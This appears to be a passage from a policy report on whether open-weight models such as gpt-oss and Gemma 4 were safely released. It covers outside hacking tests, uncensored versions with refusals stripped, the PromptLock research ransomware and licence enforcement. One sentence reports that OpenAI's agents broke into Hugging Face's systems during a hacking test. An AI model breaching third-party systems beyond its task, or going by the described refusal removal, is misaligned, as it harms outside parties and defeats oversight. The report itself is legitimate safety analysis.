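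A low score from an outside tester is therefore weak evidence that gpt-oss is safe. If two competent organisations can get such different scores from the unmodified model, an attacker with better software might well score higher than either.

Meta's tests of longer attacks were more favourable to OpenAI's conclusion. Meta had gpt-oss try to break into ten practice machines from the training site Hack the Box, and told it what kinds of flaws were present and which steps to take. When the model failed a step, Meta supplied the answer and let it continue. Even with this help, gpt-oss took over none of the machines and completed an average of 41.9% of the steps. On 12 tasks that required turning a flaw in a compiled program into a working attack, it succeeded on two, both easy.

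These results fit OpenAI's finding that no version of gpt-oss could complete a cyber range without hints. Nobody appears to have published a test of gpt-oss on OpenAI's ranges with the newer agent software that helped later models pass them, so it is unclear how much of the failure was due to the software.

### Finding flaws in real software

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with restricted access, had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort tested whether small open models could recognise some of the same flaws. Fort argues that the system around a model matters more than the model itself, and works at AISLE, a company that sells such a system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

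Fort cut out the relevant piece of code and asked each model to assess it. The models had no tools and did not have to search a whole program for the flaw.

| Task | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot a serious memory flaw in the FreeBSD operating system | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Analyse a subtle 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system (Fort's grade) | A+ | C | B+ |
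| Recognise that suspicious-looking code is not exploitable | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| Recognise that the FreeBSD flaw has been fixed, in three runs | Correct each time | Wrong each time | No result given |

gpt-oss-120b did strikingly well on the OpenBSD flaw, and proposed essentially the same fix that the OpenBSD developers made. But Fort says plainly that these experiments do not show that open models can find a flaw and turn it into an attack on their own.

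The false alarms show why the rest of the work is hard. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but wrongly flags 5% of the others will produce about 510 reports, only one in 51 of them real, and an attacker needs a quick way to check them. A model that flagged nearly everything, as gpt-oss-20b might if its mistake on the fixed code was typical, would save almost no work. The larger model's three correct answers are encouraging for someone who wants to use it, but a model that raised a false alarm half the time would still get three in a row right one time in eight.

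Semgrep, which sells tools for checking code, repeated part of the experiment in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models the whole file instead of only the relevant function, and asked each model eight times to find the flaw. None correctly found either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw. They did better when given only the function, but still not reliably. The five included two open models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba, but not gpt-oss or Gemma.

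OpenAI's High threshold covers automating the work of finding and exploiting useful flaws. Fort's results show that gpt-oss can help with one part of that work once someone has chosen the right code. An attacker could write software to choose the code, and AISLE's business depends on such software, but no one has publicly shown that gpt-oss would find and exploit new flaws with it.

### How little of the evidence covers Gemma

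Fort's test provides one of the few outside results on Gemma 4's potentially dangerous abilities, and it consists of a few short exercises. Marshall and colleagues tested several Gemini models but no Gemma models. Meta and CAISI also left Gemma out of their comparisons.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which reports results for two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI chose them because each was a candidate for the most capable open model at hacking when it came out. This is a reasonable priority for a government body, but a small model like Gemma 4 will rarely qualify, however many people use it.

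The lack of outside tests matters more for Gemma 4 than for gpt-oss, because outsiders can check OpenAI's biology scores against Meta's results but have no such scores from Google. SecureBio's tests would run on Gemma 4 as easily as on gpt-oss.

### Versions without refusals

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face, published between January 2024 and early March 2026, whose makers had deliberately removed the safety training that makes models refuse requests. Other users had repackaged these into 8,164 compressed copies, many of which can run on ordinary computers.

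About 57% of the models came from Western developers, and Gemma accounted for 17% of the Western models whose origin was clear. That is roughly a tenth of everything 10a Labs found, or about 1,200 entries, including repackaged copies. Google had counted more than 100,000 modified versions of Gemma by 2026, so those openly advertised as having no refusals were probably around 1% of the total. However, the search relied heavily on keywords and would have missed many models whose makers did not advertise that they had removed refusals.

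10a Labs gives no separate figure for gpt-oss. Llama, Gemma and Mistral together made up 84% of the Western models, so gpt-oss could account for at most 16% of them. It had been available for only the last seven of the 26 months. Gemma 4 came out after the count ended. 10a Labs counted published models, not downloads, so its figures do not show how many people use them.

The count shows that removing refusals became much easier. Until November 2025, people published about 89 new original models with refusals removed each month. After someone released a program that automated the process, the rate rose to about 338 a month. Versions without refusals are therefore likely to appear soon after a popular open model is released.

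Taking down repackaged models achieves little. One account that had published 936 of them later disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies are still in circulation, according to 10a Labs.

OpenAI assumed that people would remove gpt-oss's refusals and tested a version without them, so none of this refutes its assessment. That version was probably more compliant than most public ones. Its refusal rate was near zero, whereas a study by Sokhansanj, cited by 10a Labs, found that uncensored models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

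The same defence does not work for Gemma 4, because Google's published content tests do not cover a version whose refusals someone has removed.

10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that were built on uncensored models. An AI model classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could have legitimate uses. The 25% is a rough estimate because nobody checked a sample of the AI's classifications by hand, and it doesn't measure attacks or victims.

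### Documented misuse

The best-known case of malware built on gpt-oss turned out to be a university research project. In August 2025, weeks after the release, the security company ESET announced what it described as the first known AI-powered ransomware (malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment) and named it PromptLock. ITPro reported in *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware* that PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b to write its malicious scripts while it ran.

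ESET had found samples of the ransomware on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files for checking. According to Security Boulevard's *NYU Scientists Develop, ESET Detects First AI-Powered Ransomware* (2025), ESET had not seen it used in an actual attack. Two days after the announcement, ESET learned that researchers at New York University had made it. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says the researchers wanted to show that language models could carry out complete attacks without the user knowing how to code. ESET then corrected its account, and The Hacker News (2025) added the correction to its story.

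PromptLock is therefore a capability demonstration, not an example of criminal use. It shows that even the smaller gpt-oss model can write working code for parts of a ransomware attack. But the steps ESET described (searching a computer's files, copying some of them out and encrypting them) all happen after the program is running on the victim's machine, and criminals have had software for them for years. The High threshold concerns whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, including breaking in.

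ESET could connect PromptLock to gpt-oss because the program contained its own prompts and specified the model by name. Most misuse would leave no such trace. If someone uses a local copy of gpt-oss to draft a fraudulent email or improve malware, the finished text or code may not show which model produced it.

Developers can see more of how a model is used when they host it. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported banning ChatGPT accounts whose users were trying to develop malware, including software for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. OpenAI linked the accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because it had also seen the users post evidence of their work in a Telegram channel. If the same people had used gpt-oss, investigators might still have found the Telegram posts, but they would have had no accounts to match them with.

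So far, there is evidence that people have removed Gemma's refusals, but not that they have used it in attacks. The GitHub projects that 10a Labs found use models from many families, and 30% of them use a single family of uncensored models, so it would be wrong to count them all as misuse of gpt-oss or Gemma.

### What the lack of known incidents shows

By December 2026, gpt-oss had been public for 16 months and Gemma 4 for eight. No catastrophe involving either was known, which is some evidence for both assessments. The strength of that evidence depends on whether anyone would have traced an incident to the model.

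Suppose that if gpt-oss were dangerous, people would have caused three serious incidents with it by now, and that investigators would trace each one to the model with probability d. If the three are independent, the chance that none would be publicly linked to gpt-oss is

(1 − d)³.

If d is 90%, the chance is only 0.1%, so silence is strong evidence of safety. If d is 10%, the chance is 73%, and someone who at first thought there was a 10% chance that gpt-oss was dangerous should lower that estimate only to about 7.5%.

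d probably depends on the kind of harm. An attack that killed thousands of people would lead to a huge investigation, which might well recover the attacker's computer. Fraud and ordinary hacking are far more common, and police rarely examine which software the criminal used. The lack of reported cases is therefore most informative about the severe harms that the thresholds cover. But very few people attempt such attacks, so even a model somewhat over the threshold might not have caused one in 16 months.

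Attackers may also prefer other models. gpt-oss was among the best open models for hacking when it came out, but by November 2025 Kimi K2 Thinking had overtaken it on CVE-Bench, one of CAISI's two cyber benchmarks, by 50.5% to 42.2%. The gap has grown since. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested newer models on 1,148 simulated networks that each required several linked steps to attack. Kimi K3 completed 55.7% of the attacks when given relatively detailed information about the task and 15.4% when given the least. Running a strong open model can also be cheap. AISI estimated that a long attempt at one of its cyber ranges cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

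People can get answers to dangerous biology questions from an open-weight model without modifying it. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1, as released, answered 379 of their 398 questions.

Still, many people choose a model for convenience. Of the models 10a Labs studied, 41% had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which makes them small enough to run on a laptop but weaker than gpt-oss-120b or the largest Gemma. PromptLock, which was built by researchers, also used the smaller gpt-oss model. A skilled group planning a major attack would have good reason to use a stronger model, but people without expensive hardware may keep using gpt-oss and Gemma for years.

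If attackers have ignored gpt-oss because they have better options, its release has probably added little harm, but that would not show that OpenAI judged the model's capabilities correctly. Repeating the hostile fine-tuning with the training data and agent software of late 2026 would test that judgment better than another year without a known incident.

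## Licence terms of gpt-oss, Gemma and Llama

A licence sets the conditions for using a developer's model. It restrains people who have a reason to obey it. A bank that wants to run a chatbot will read and follow the terms. A cloud company that sells access to the model has assets and a reputation to protect, so a letter from the developer may be enough to stop it from breaching them. Someone who runs the model on a laptop to commit fraud can ignore the terms, because the model works just as well without permission.

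OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict what people use the work for. Google wrote its own, stricter terms for the first three generations of Gemma and then switched to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4. Meta's Llama licence is the best-known example of such stricter terms.

### The old Gemma terms

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified on 1 April 2026, still apply to the older Gemma models. Users may not break the law with Gemma or use it for anything banned by Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*. The version of the policy dated 21 February 2024 bans many uses, including malware, phishing, spam, harassment, pornography and tracking people without their consent. It does not mention biological or chemical weapons, but its bans on crime and on instructions for making illegal substances would cover them. Google also prohibits "attempts to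 override or circumvent safety filters".

Google tried to make these restrictions bind everyone who receives the model. Anyone who passes on Gemma or a modified version must include the restrictions in their agreement with the recipient as "an enforceable provision", and supply a copy of Google's terms. Google counts hosting as distribution, so a company that sells access to Gemma without sharing the weights has the same duties. The terms also cover models trained on Gemma's output to imitate it.

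If a user breaks Gemma's terms, Google may end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy. Google reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use it reasonably believes violates the terms. It has no control over downloaded copies, but it could cut off a customer who runs Gemma on Google Cloud, or ask another host to do the same.

If Google discovered that Gemma 3 was more dangerous than it had thought, it could not use these terms to make a user who had complied with them delete the model, because it can end the agreement only after a breach. It could add new prohibited uses, since it reserves the right to update the policy. But the terms state that they are the whole agreement "as of the date of acceptance", so an earlier user could argue that later additions do not apply to them.

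Hugging Face users must log in and accept the licence before they can download Gemma 3. According to the page for the smallest model, Google processes requests immediately, so this step records users' agreement to the terms but does not screen them.

### The Llama licence

Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025) combines safety rules with commercial ones. The safety rules are in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which prohibits malware, fraud, weapons development, espionage and military use, and cites the American laws on biological and chemical weapons. Users may not "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", or help others do so. This wording is broader than Google's because "safety measures" clearly includes a model's training to refuse harmful requests.

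Some of the prohibitions affect people with no harmful purpose. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electricity company that wants to use Llama to help manage a city's grid. Meta forbids this, even with a government certificate, because the grid is critical infrastructure.

The other main terms have little to do with safety:

- User limit: a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly active users in the month before the model's release needs a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Meta counts users only once, so a company that passes 700 million later is not affected.
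- Naming: anyone who distributes Llama, or a product containing it, must display "Built with Llama". If they use Llama or its output to train another model and distribute that model, its name must begin with "Llama".
- Lawsuits: anyone who sues over a claim that Llama infringes their intellectual property loses the licence.
- European Union: Meta grants no rights in its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people domiciled in the EU or companies based there. They may still use products that a company from elsewhere has built with those models.

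Fortune (2023) described the user limit, which first appeared in Llama 2, as a move to lock out rivals.

Meta backed up the EU restriction with a technical barrier. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* noted that when Meta released Llama 3.2, the Hugging Face pages for the multimodal models carried a message saying Meta had disallowed access in the EU. A hosting site can therefore apply a licence term when people download a model, but it cannot control copies they later share.

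Meta has since used both approaches. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) covered the August release of Muse Glimmer, which competes directly with the largest Gemma 4. According to the hosting company Baseten, Meta published it under Apache 2.0 with a usage policy, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a much larger model in October, with 816 billion parameters, under a new licence with "limited commercial terms". Meta's safety case for that model rests on extra safety training and on its finding that the model met the thresholds in its framework. The announcement mentions only commercial licence terms.

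### Apache 2.0 and OpenAI's usage policy

The Apache Software Foundation published Apache 2.0 in 2004 for ordinary software. It gives everyone a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence to use, modify and redistribute the work, including commercially. People who pass on copies must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark any files they have changed. The licence grants no right to the developer's trademarks, and users lose their patent licence if they sue someone claiming that the work infringes a patent. A user who meets the conditions keeps the copyright licence permanently, whatever the developer later learns about the model.

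OpenAI added its own two-sentence *USAGE POLICY* for gpt-oss-20b. In the first sentence, OpenAI says it wants people to use its tools "safely, responsibly, and democratically" while users keep as much control as possible over how they use them. In the second, the user agrees "to comply with all applicable law".

The policy only requires users to obey the law, which they have to do anyway, and OpenAI does not specify a penalty for breaking it. OpenAI's help page describes the permissions in Apache 2.0 as "subject to" the policy, but a breach probably would not end them, because following the policy is not one of the licence's conditions. OpenAI could argue that the policy is a separate agreement and sue for breach of that, but it would still have no claim against someone who used gpt-oss for something harmful but legal.

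OpenAI does not serve gpt-oss through its own API or ChatGPT, so it cannot cut off a user's access to the models by closing an account. At launch, it named many partners that would host or distribute the models, including Amazon's cloud service and Together AI. These companies can set rules for their own customers, and those rules may be stricter than OpenAI's.

### Why Google changed the Gemma licence

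When Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026, it said it had changed the licence to Apache 2.0 in response to feedback and wanted to support developers "without restrictive barriers".

According to VentureBeat, Gemma performed well, but companies' lawyers had to review its custom terms, compliance staff raised unusual cases, and Google could change the rules. Many companies chose models from Mistral or Alibaba instead, it reported. With Gemma 4, VentureBeat wrote, they could start evaluating the model "without a call to legal first". It had earlier called the Apache licence the biggest feature of the gpt-oss release and contrasted it with Meta's licence. VentureBeat writes for business readers, so its coverage is better evidence of what corporate customers wanted than of what developers in general thought.

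None of these reasons concerns safety. Google listed the Prohibited Use Policy among its measures against malicious use in the Gemma 3 model card, but did not explain in the Gemma 4 announcement why a much more capable model no longer needed the policy. The most charitable explanation is that Google thought the policy had achieved very little.

gpt-oss and Gemma 4 are therefore both available without any binding limit on use beyond the law, and the safety argument for each rests on the developer's assessment. For the severe harms in the safety frameworks, this changes little, because someone willing to kill thousands of people will not be deterred by a breach of contract. It matters more for fraud, harassment and other harms that fall below the thresholds. Google's old terms covered many of these, and a finding that Gemma 4 is below a Critical Capability Level does not.

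### A host that offers a model without refusals

Suppose Alice removes the refusals from a model and publishes the result. A company, Hostco, sells online access to Alice's version, with no filters and no rules for customers. One customer, Carl, uses it to write phishing emails. The table shows who would breach each set of terms.

| | Gemma 3 | Llama 4 | gpt-oss and Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Probably, depending on what "safety filters" means | Yes | No, if she includes the licence and marks the files she changed |
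| Hostco | Yes, because it did not pass on Google's restrictions | Very probably, because it offers functions that Meta disabled | No |
| Carl | Yes | Yes | Not of Apache 2.0, but he is breaking the law and, with gpt-oss, OpenAI's policy |
| What the developer can do | End the licence, demand deletion and sue | End the licence, demand deletion and sue | Report Carl to the police, or ask Hostco and the site with Alice's files to act voluntarily |

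Alice has a reasonable defence under the Gemma terms. Google does not define "safety filters", and such filters normally sit outside the model, so she could argue that she never touched one.

She could also start from the pre-trained version of Gemma 3, which has no refusal training to remove. Hostco would still have to pass on Google's restrictions, and Carl would still be in breach.

Under Llama 4's terms, whether Hostco has a licence also depends on where it is based. If it were a French company and the model were multimodal, it would have no licence, however good its filters were. An American competitor could offer French customers a product that includes the same model.

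Hostco is the easiest target in practice because the developer can find it. It has an address and paying customers, and it has to advertise. Alice may be anonymous, and only Hostco can connect Carl to his emails. Like OpenAI with gpt-oss, Meta cannot see how people use downloaded copies of Llama and relies on others to report violations.

If Google or Meta shut down Hostco's service, Carl would lose convenient access to a model that he may lack the hardware or skill to run himself. This is the most useful thing the restrictive licences can do. But Alice's files would still be in circulation, and another host could use them. With gpt-oss or Gemma 4, the developer wouldn't even have a contractual right to demand that Hostco stop.

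### Enforcement

Neither Google nor Meta appears to have sued anyone for breaking the use restrictions on Gemma or Llama, though there were many possible targets. 10a Labs counted roughly 1,200 Gemma entries without refusals, all of which appeared while Google's restrictive terms were the only ones available. Google may have sent private warnings or asked websites to remove some of them, but if so, most of the copies remained online.

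The companies may also have doubted that they would win. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that such terms may not be enforceable, mainly because copyright probably does not protect model weights.

A copyright licence gives permission for something that would otherwise be illegal, such as copying a program. American copyright law protects works by human authors, but a training program sets a model's weights automatically. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, people do not need permission to copy them, even after a developer ends their licence. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that breaking the conditions of an open-source licence could be copyright infringement, but that case concerned model railway software written by human programmers.

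A developer could instead sue for breach of contract, which requires an agreement. Clicking to accept Google's terms on Hugging Face is good evidence that the first person to download Gemma 3 agreed to them, but someone who got a copy from that person may never have seen them. Google tries to address this by treating any use of Gemma as acceptance and by requiring each distributor to pass the restrictions on, but this fails as soon as one distributor leaves them out. Henderson and Lemley add that federal copyright law may override contract claims that try to recreate a copyright where none exists.

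Winning in court might not achieve much either. Courts usually award damages for the loss a breach caused, and a company that gives its model away would struggle to show that Carl's emails caused it any loss. An order to stop would be more useful, but the company would need to identify the person to name in it, and that person would need to be within reach of a court that could enforce it.

Doubts about whether copyright protects model weights matter less for gpt-oss than for models under restrictive licences. A lack of copyright protection would undermine a restrictive licence, but it would change little for gpt-oss because Apache 2.0 is already permissive.

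### The arguments over use restrictions

Meta defends its licence as a way to balance open access with protections against misuse. The practical argument is that restrictions are easy to impose and some people obey them. Large hosting companies generally want to avoid disputes with the developers whose models they sell, and a written rule gives them a reason to turn away a bad customer. A developer can also cite the rule when asking a website to remove a file, even if it might not hold up in court. A licence that stopped a few commercial services from selling phishing tools would do some good even if determined attackers ignored it.

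Supporters of open source object that the burden falls mostly on people who were never going to cause harm. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, does not accept licences that restrict use in particular fields, and its definition gives genetic research as an example. On that ground alone, neither the old Gemma terms nor the Llama licence qualifies. The OSAI Index, which tracks how open AI models are, notes that the Initiative does not recognise the Llama 4 licence. *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, a discussion on the Initiative's forum, includes complaints about "open washing" and the exclusion of Europeans.

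The objection is strongest where a company mixes safety with its own interests. Requiring a product to display "Built with Llama" or a large competitor to ask Meta for permission doesn't make anyone safer. Including such terms alongside a ban on weapons development makes it harder to take the whole document seriously as a safety measure. Private rules can also be much broader than the law, and the company that wrote them decides when to enforce them. Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators distinguish between good and bad uses of AI. A law would also apply to people who never accepted a licence, although the police would have as much trouble as the company finding someone who uses a private copy.

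Restrictions can also hinder safety research. The ban on removing safety measures from Llama 4 has no exception for researchers, who would have to ask Meta for permission case by case. An outside team would therefore need Meta's consent to repeat OpenAI's hostile fine-tuning on Llama 4 and check whether Meta had underestimated the danger. The Gemma policy makes an exception for scientific work only in its rule on sexual content. The licence for gpt-oss and Gemma 4 doesn't require consent for such fine-tuning.

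## Whether a threshold has ever stopped an open release

There is no public case of OpenAI or Google withholding an open-weight model because it had reached a danger threshold. The closest case is OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss in July 2025, which ended with the model's release about three weeks later.

### What the two readings predict

If openness really depends on safety, then over enough releases the thresholds should lead a developer to withhold a model it wanted to publish, or at least to delay or weaken one. If the assessments only justify commercial choices, the developer should publish the models that would lose it few sales and keep the rest closed, whatever the tests show.

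The release of gpt-oss fits both readings. OpenAI found the model below its High threshold, but it also had little to lose by giving it away. The larger gpt-oss model performed close to o4-mini, which the GPT-5 system card lists as the predecessor of gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI launched gpt-5-thinking-mini two days after gpt-oss.

A threshold can also affect releases without any visible refusal, because a developer that expects a large open model to fail its tests may decide not to train one. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a search for the worst case "when preparing to train and release gpt-oss", so OpenAI was considering the risks early. The company also filtered the training data to try to weaken the model, though as a precaution and not in response to a failed test.

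### Why one approval says little

Suppose an outsider thinks a company's assessor is equally likely to be strict or lenient. A strict assessor usually rejects a dangerous model, while a lenient one approves almost anything the company wants to publish. Suppose also that a strict assessor approves 95% of models that are far below the threshold, and a lenient one approves 99%. These figures are invented for illustration. After one such approval, Bayes' rule gives

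P(strict | approval) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.49.

The outsider started at 50% and has learned almost nothing. The table repeats the calculation for more capable models, again with invented approval rates.

| Model | Strict assessor approves | Lenient assessor approves | Chance of strictness after approval | Chance of strictness after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the threshold | 95% | 99% | 49% | 83% |
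| Close to the threshold | 50% | 99% | 34% | 98% |
| Above the threshold | 10% | 99% | 9% | 99% |

Approvals never raise the chance that an assessor is strict, however many there are, because a lenient assessor approves every kind of model at least as often as a strict one. After ten independent approvals of weak models, that chance would be about 40%. A single refusal would be far more informative, but neither OpenAI nor Google has announced one for an open model.

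In cybersecurity, gpt-oss belongs in the first row of the table. In biology it was closer to the threshold, so its approval there should make an outsider slightly more suspicious.

How a company tests a model is better evidence of its strictness than whether it approves the release. Suppose a strict assessor would run hostile fine-tuning 80% of the time and a lenient one 30% of the time. An outsider who sees a company run this test and approve a weak model should then put the chance that the company is strict at about 72%. This favours OpenAI over Google, which has published no such test of Gemma. But a lenient company might also run the test if it expected the model to pass and wanted the credit. If it would do so 60% of the time, the chance of strictness falls to 56%.

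### The two delays of gpt-oss

OpenAI had planned to release its open model in early summer 2025. On 10 June, Altman wrote that it would come "later this summer but not june" because the research team had done something "unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is delaying its next model* (2025). In the post, he gave no safety reason for the delay.

On 11 July, days before the new launch date, Altman postponed the model again. In the announcement, which BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* reproduces, he wrote that OpenAI needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and was not sure how long this would take. He also wrote that weights cannot be pulled back once they are out. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, a research leader at the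 company, who called the model "phenomenal" but said "This one can't be deprecated". OpenAI released the model on 5 August.

Altman did not say which areas needed review or what result would have stopped the release. OpenAI is not known to have changed the model because of anything it found in those weeks. The researchers did most of their tests on a near-final version, and some training continued afterwards, but they describe that version as similar in capability to the final one. The model also does not seem to have become weaker. Before the delay, The Decoder reported that it was expected to match o3-mini, and according to the gpt-oss model card, the larger model surpassed o3-mini.

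The assessment's comparison with Kimi K2, which strengthened the case for release, probably does date from the delay. Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K2 in the same week that Altman postponed gpt-oss, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*, so OpenAI must have done most of the comparison after the date it had first meant to publish.

Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, took the delay as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep up with Chinese open models. The appearance of a strong rival could have given OpenAI a commercial reason to want more time, though there is no evidence that this was its motive. Waiting also left the attention on Kimi K2 for three weeks, a disadvantage that a company concerned only with its market position might not have accepted. The delay is therefore modest evidence that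 OpenAI took the tests seriously, but it doesn't show that a bad result would have stopped the release.

OpenAI had held back open weights once before, in February 2019, when it declined to publish the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It published the model that November. OpenAI had no Preparedness Framework at the time, so the delay was a judgement about one model rather than the result of a threshold.

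### OpenAI's models above the threshold

The table lists OpenAI's main High and Critical designations. OpenAI dates the first model it designated High in cybersecurity to February 2026, and Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* (2026) gives the day of Altman's announcement. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* covers the specialised model OpenAI released in August.

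| Date | Model | Area and level | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | Biology: High | No |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5, reasoning version | Biology: High, as a precaution | No |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI's first High model in cybersecurity | Cybersecurity: High | No |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Biology and cybersecurity: High | No |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Cybersecurity: High | No |
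| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Cybersecurity: Critical | No |

OpenAI has not published the weights of any model it treats as High or Critical. If it had, the claim that its openness is conditional would be false. But the fact that it hasn't is only weak evidence for the claim, because those models were its flagship products and it had an obvious commercial reason to keep their weights private.

Models below the threshold are more informative, and OpenAI has kept most of those closed too. It judged o3 to be below High in all three areas and never released its weights. The GPT-5 system card applied the High designation to the reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, but OpenAI has kept the faster gpt-5-main closed as well. The threshold may set an upper limit on what OpenAI will release, but the company decides on other grounds which models below it to release.

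OpenAI does not appear to have cited the High threshold as its reason for keeping any model's weights private. When it announces a High model, it describes the safeguards on the hosted service. The company would naturally cite the threshold only if it had considered releasing the weights, and there is no sign that it considered this for GPT-5 or Astra.

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft may also have limited which models it could release openly. In its October 2025 account of a new agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI wrote that it was "now able to release open weight models that meet requisite capability criteria". It did not explain the criteria, which could be meant to protect Microsoft's commercial interests or public safety. OpenAI could therefore keep a strong model closed because of its own framework, its agreement with Microsoft or its wish to sell access.

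The conditional reading explains fairly well why OpenAI has released no new general-purpose open model since August 2025. Its researchers warned at the time that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and perhaps OpenAI has since decided privately that any worthwhile successor to gpt-oss would do so. But a loss of interest in open models would also explain the lack of releases. If OpenAI has tested a candidate and rejected it, saying so would help outsiders tell which explanation is right, and it could do this without publishing anything dangerous about the model.

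### Delays to closed models

OpenAI's framework has slowed closed models. When OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, it paused any internal work on the model that was not being done under stricter security requirements. It also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and launched the model on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement. *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI began with business customers in its trusted access programme and planned to add others over the following days.

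In August, OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. It had also paused some training for two weeks, but the immediate reason was an accident, not a threshold. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of hacking ability.

This is the best available evidence that an assessment can change what OpenAI does. A purely lenient assessor would have had little reason to report that Astra might be Critical, although the label also advertised the model's power. But OpenAI could respond by adding safeguards, and it was selling the model within a month. If an open model reached the same level, OpenAI would have to give up the release, and its acceptance of a four-week delay does not show that it would do so.

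With a closed model, a developer can compromise by offering a more permissive version only to selected users. OpenAI offers GPT-5.6-Cyber only to professionals it has vetted, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. In an OpenAI test of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, while the standard version of GPT-5.6 with its guardrails completed 1.5%. If OpenAI released the weights of the permissive version openly, it could not limit that version to defenders.

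Governments can limit releases too, as the US government did with GPT-5.6. According to *OpenAI launching most advanced GPT model after delaying release* (2026), Chinese authorities have talked to technology companies about restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. If China did this, some of the strongest open releases could stop for reasons unrelated to the developers' own thresholds.

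The clearer examples of capability findings affecting open weights come from Chinese developers. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 and Moonshot removed security material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because of what the models could do, though both companies still published them. OpenAI has not reported delaying gpt-oss or changing its weights in response to a test result, apart from taking three more weeks to test it.

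### Was a larger Gemma held back?

Google may have built a much larger Gemma 4 than any it has released. Before the launch, *Google's Gemma 4 Spotted Testing on Arena* reported that a model on the public leaderboard had identified itself as Gemma 4, and that Google planned versions with 2, 4 and 120 billion parameters. The self-identification is weak evidence on its own, because models often misidentify themselves. But a Reddit post by cgs019283, *Will Gemma 4 124B MoE open as well?*, says that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, mentioned a 124-billion-parameter version and then deleted the reference.

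The largest Gemma 4 model that Google has published has 31 billion parameters. If the 124-billion version existed, Google withheld it, at least for a time. The poster guessed that the reason was commercial, perhaps that the model had outperformed Gemini 3 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheaper closed models. Google might equally have found the model disappointing, or too large for the phones and personal computers it wanted Gemma to run on. It could also have had safety concerns, but nobody has produced evidence of any.

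Google has not said that it held back, delayed or limited the size of any Gemma model for safety reasons. In its Gemma 4 announcement, Google explains the smallest models in terms of memory and battery life. Its silence is weak evidence that it never withheld a Gemma model over safety. Google says it tests its open models as carefully as its closed ones, so announcing such a decision would have been useful publicity, but companies rarely discuss products they have decided not to release.

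Google has also published no threshold decision on Gemma 4, so an outsider cannot even say that the model passed.

### Critics who thought the release was reckless

Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, approved of combining an absolute threshold, a comparison with existing open models and a test of a hostile fine-tune. He called this the right rule "if getting different answers would have meant not releasing", but the public evidence cannot confirm that it would have.

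Mowshowitz nevertheless thought that releasing the models was a "huge mistake", mainly because of distillation. The gpt-oss models show their reasoning in full, so other developers can train on it and learn something about OpenAI's methods. He expected Chinese companies to do this and narrow the gap with American ones. The Preparedness Framework does not cover this harm, so gpt-oss could cause it even after passing every test in the framework.

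The prediction has not clearly come true. Epoch AI's estimates of how far open models trail closed ones rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026. The best open models are mostly Chinese, so a large boost from gpt-oss should have narrowed the gap. But nobody knows how large the gap would have been without gpt-oss, and Chinese developers could have learned from gpt-oss without catching up to closed models.

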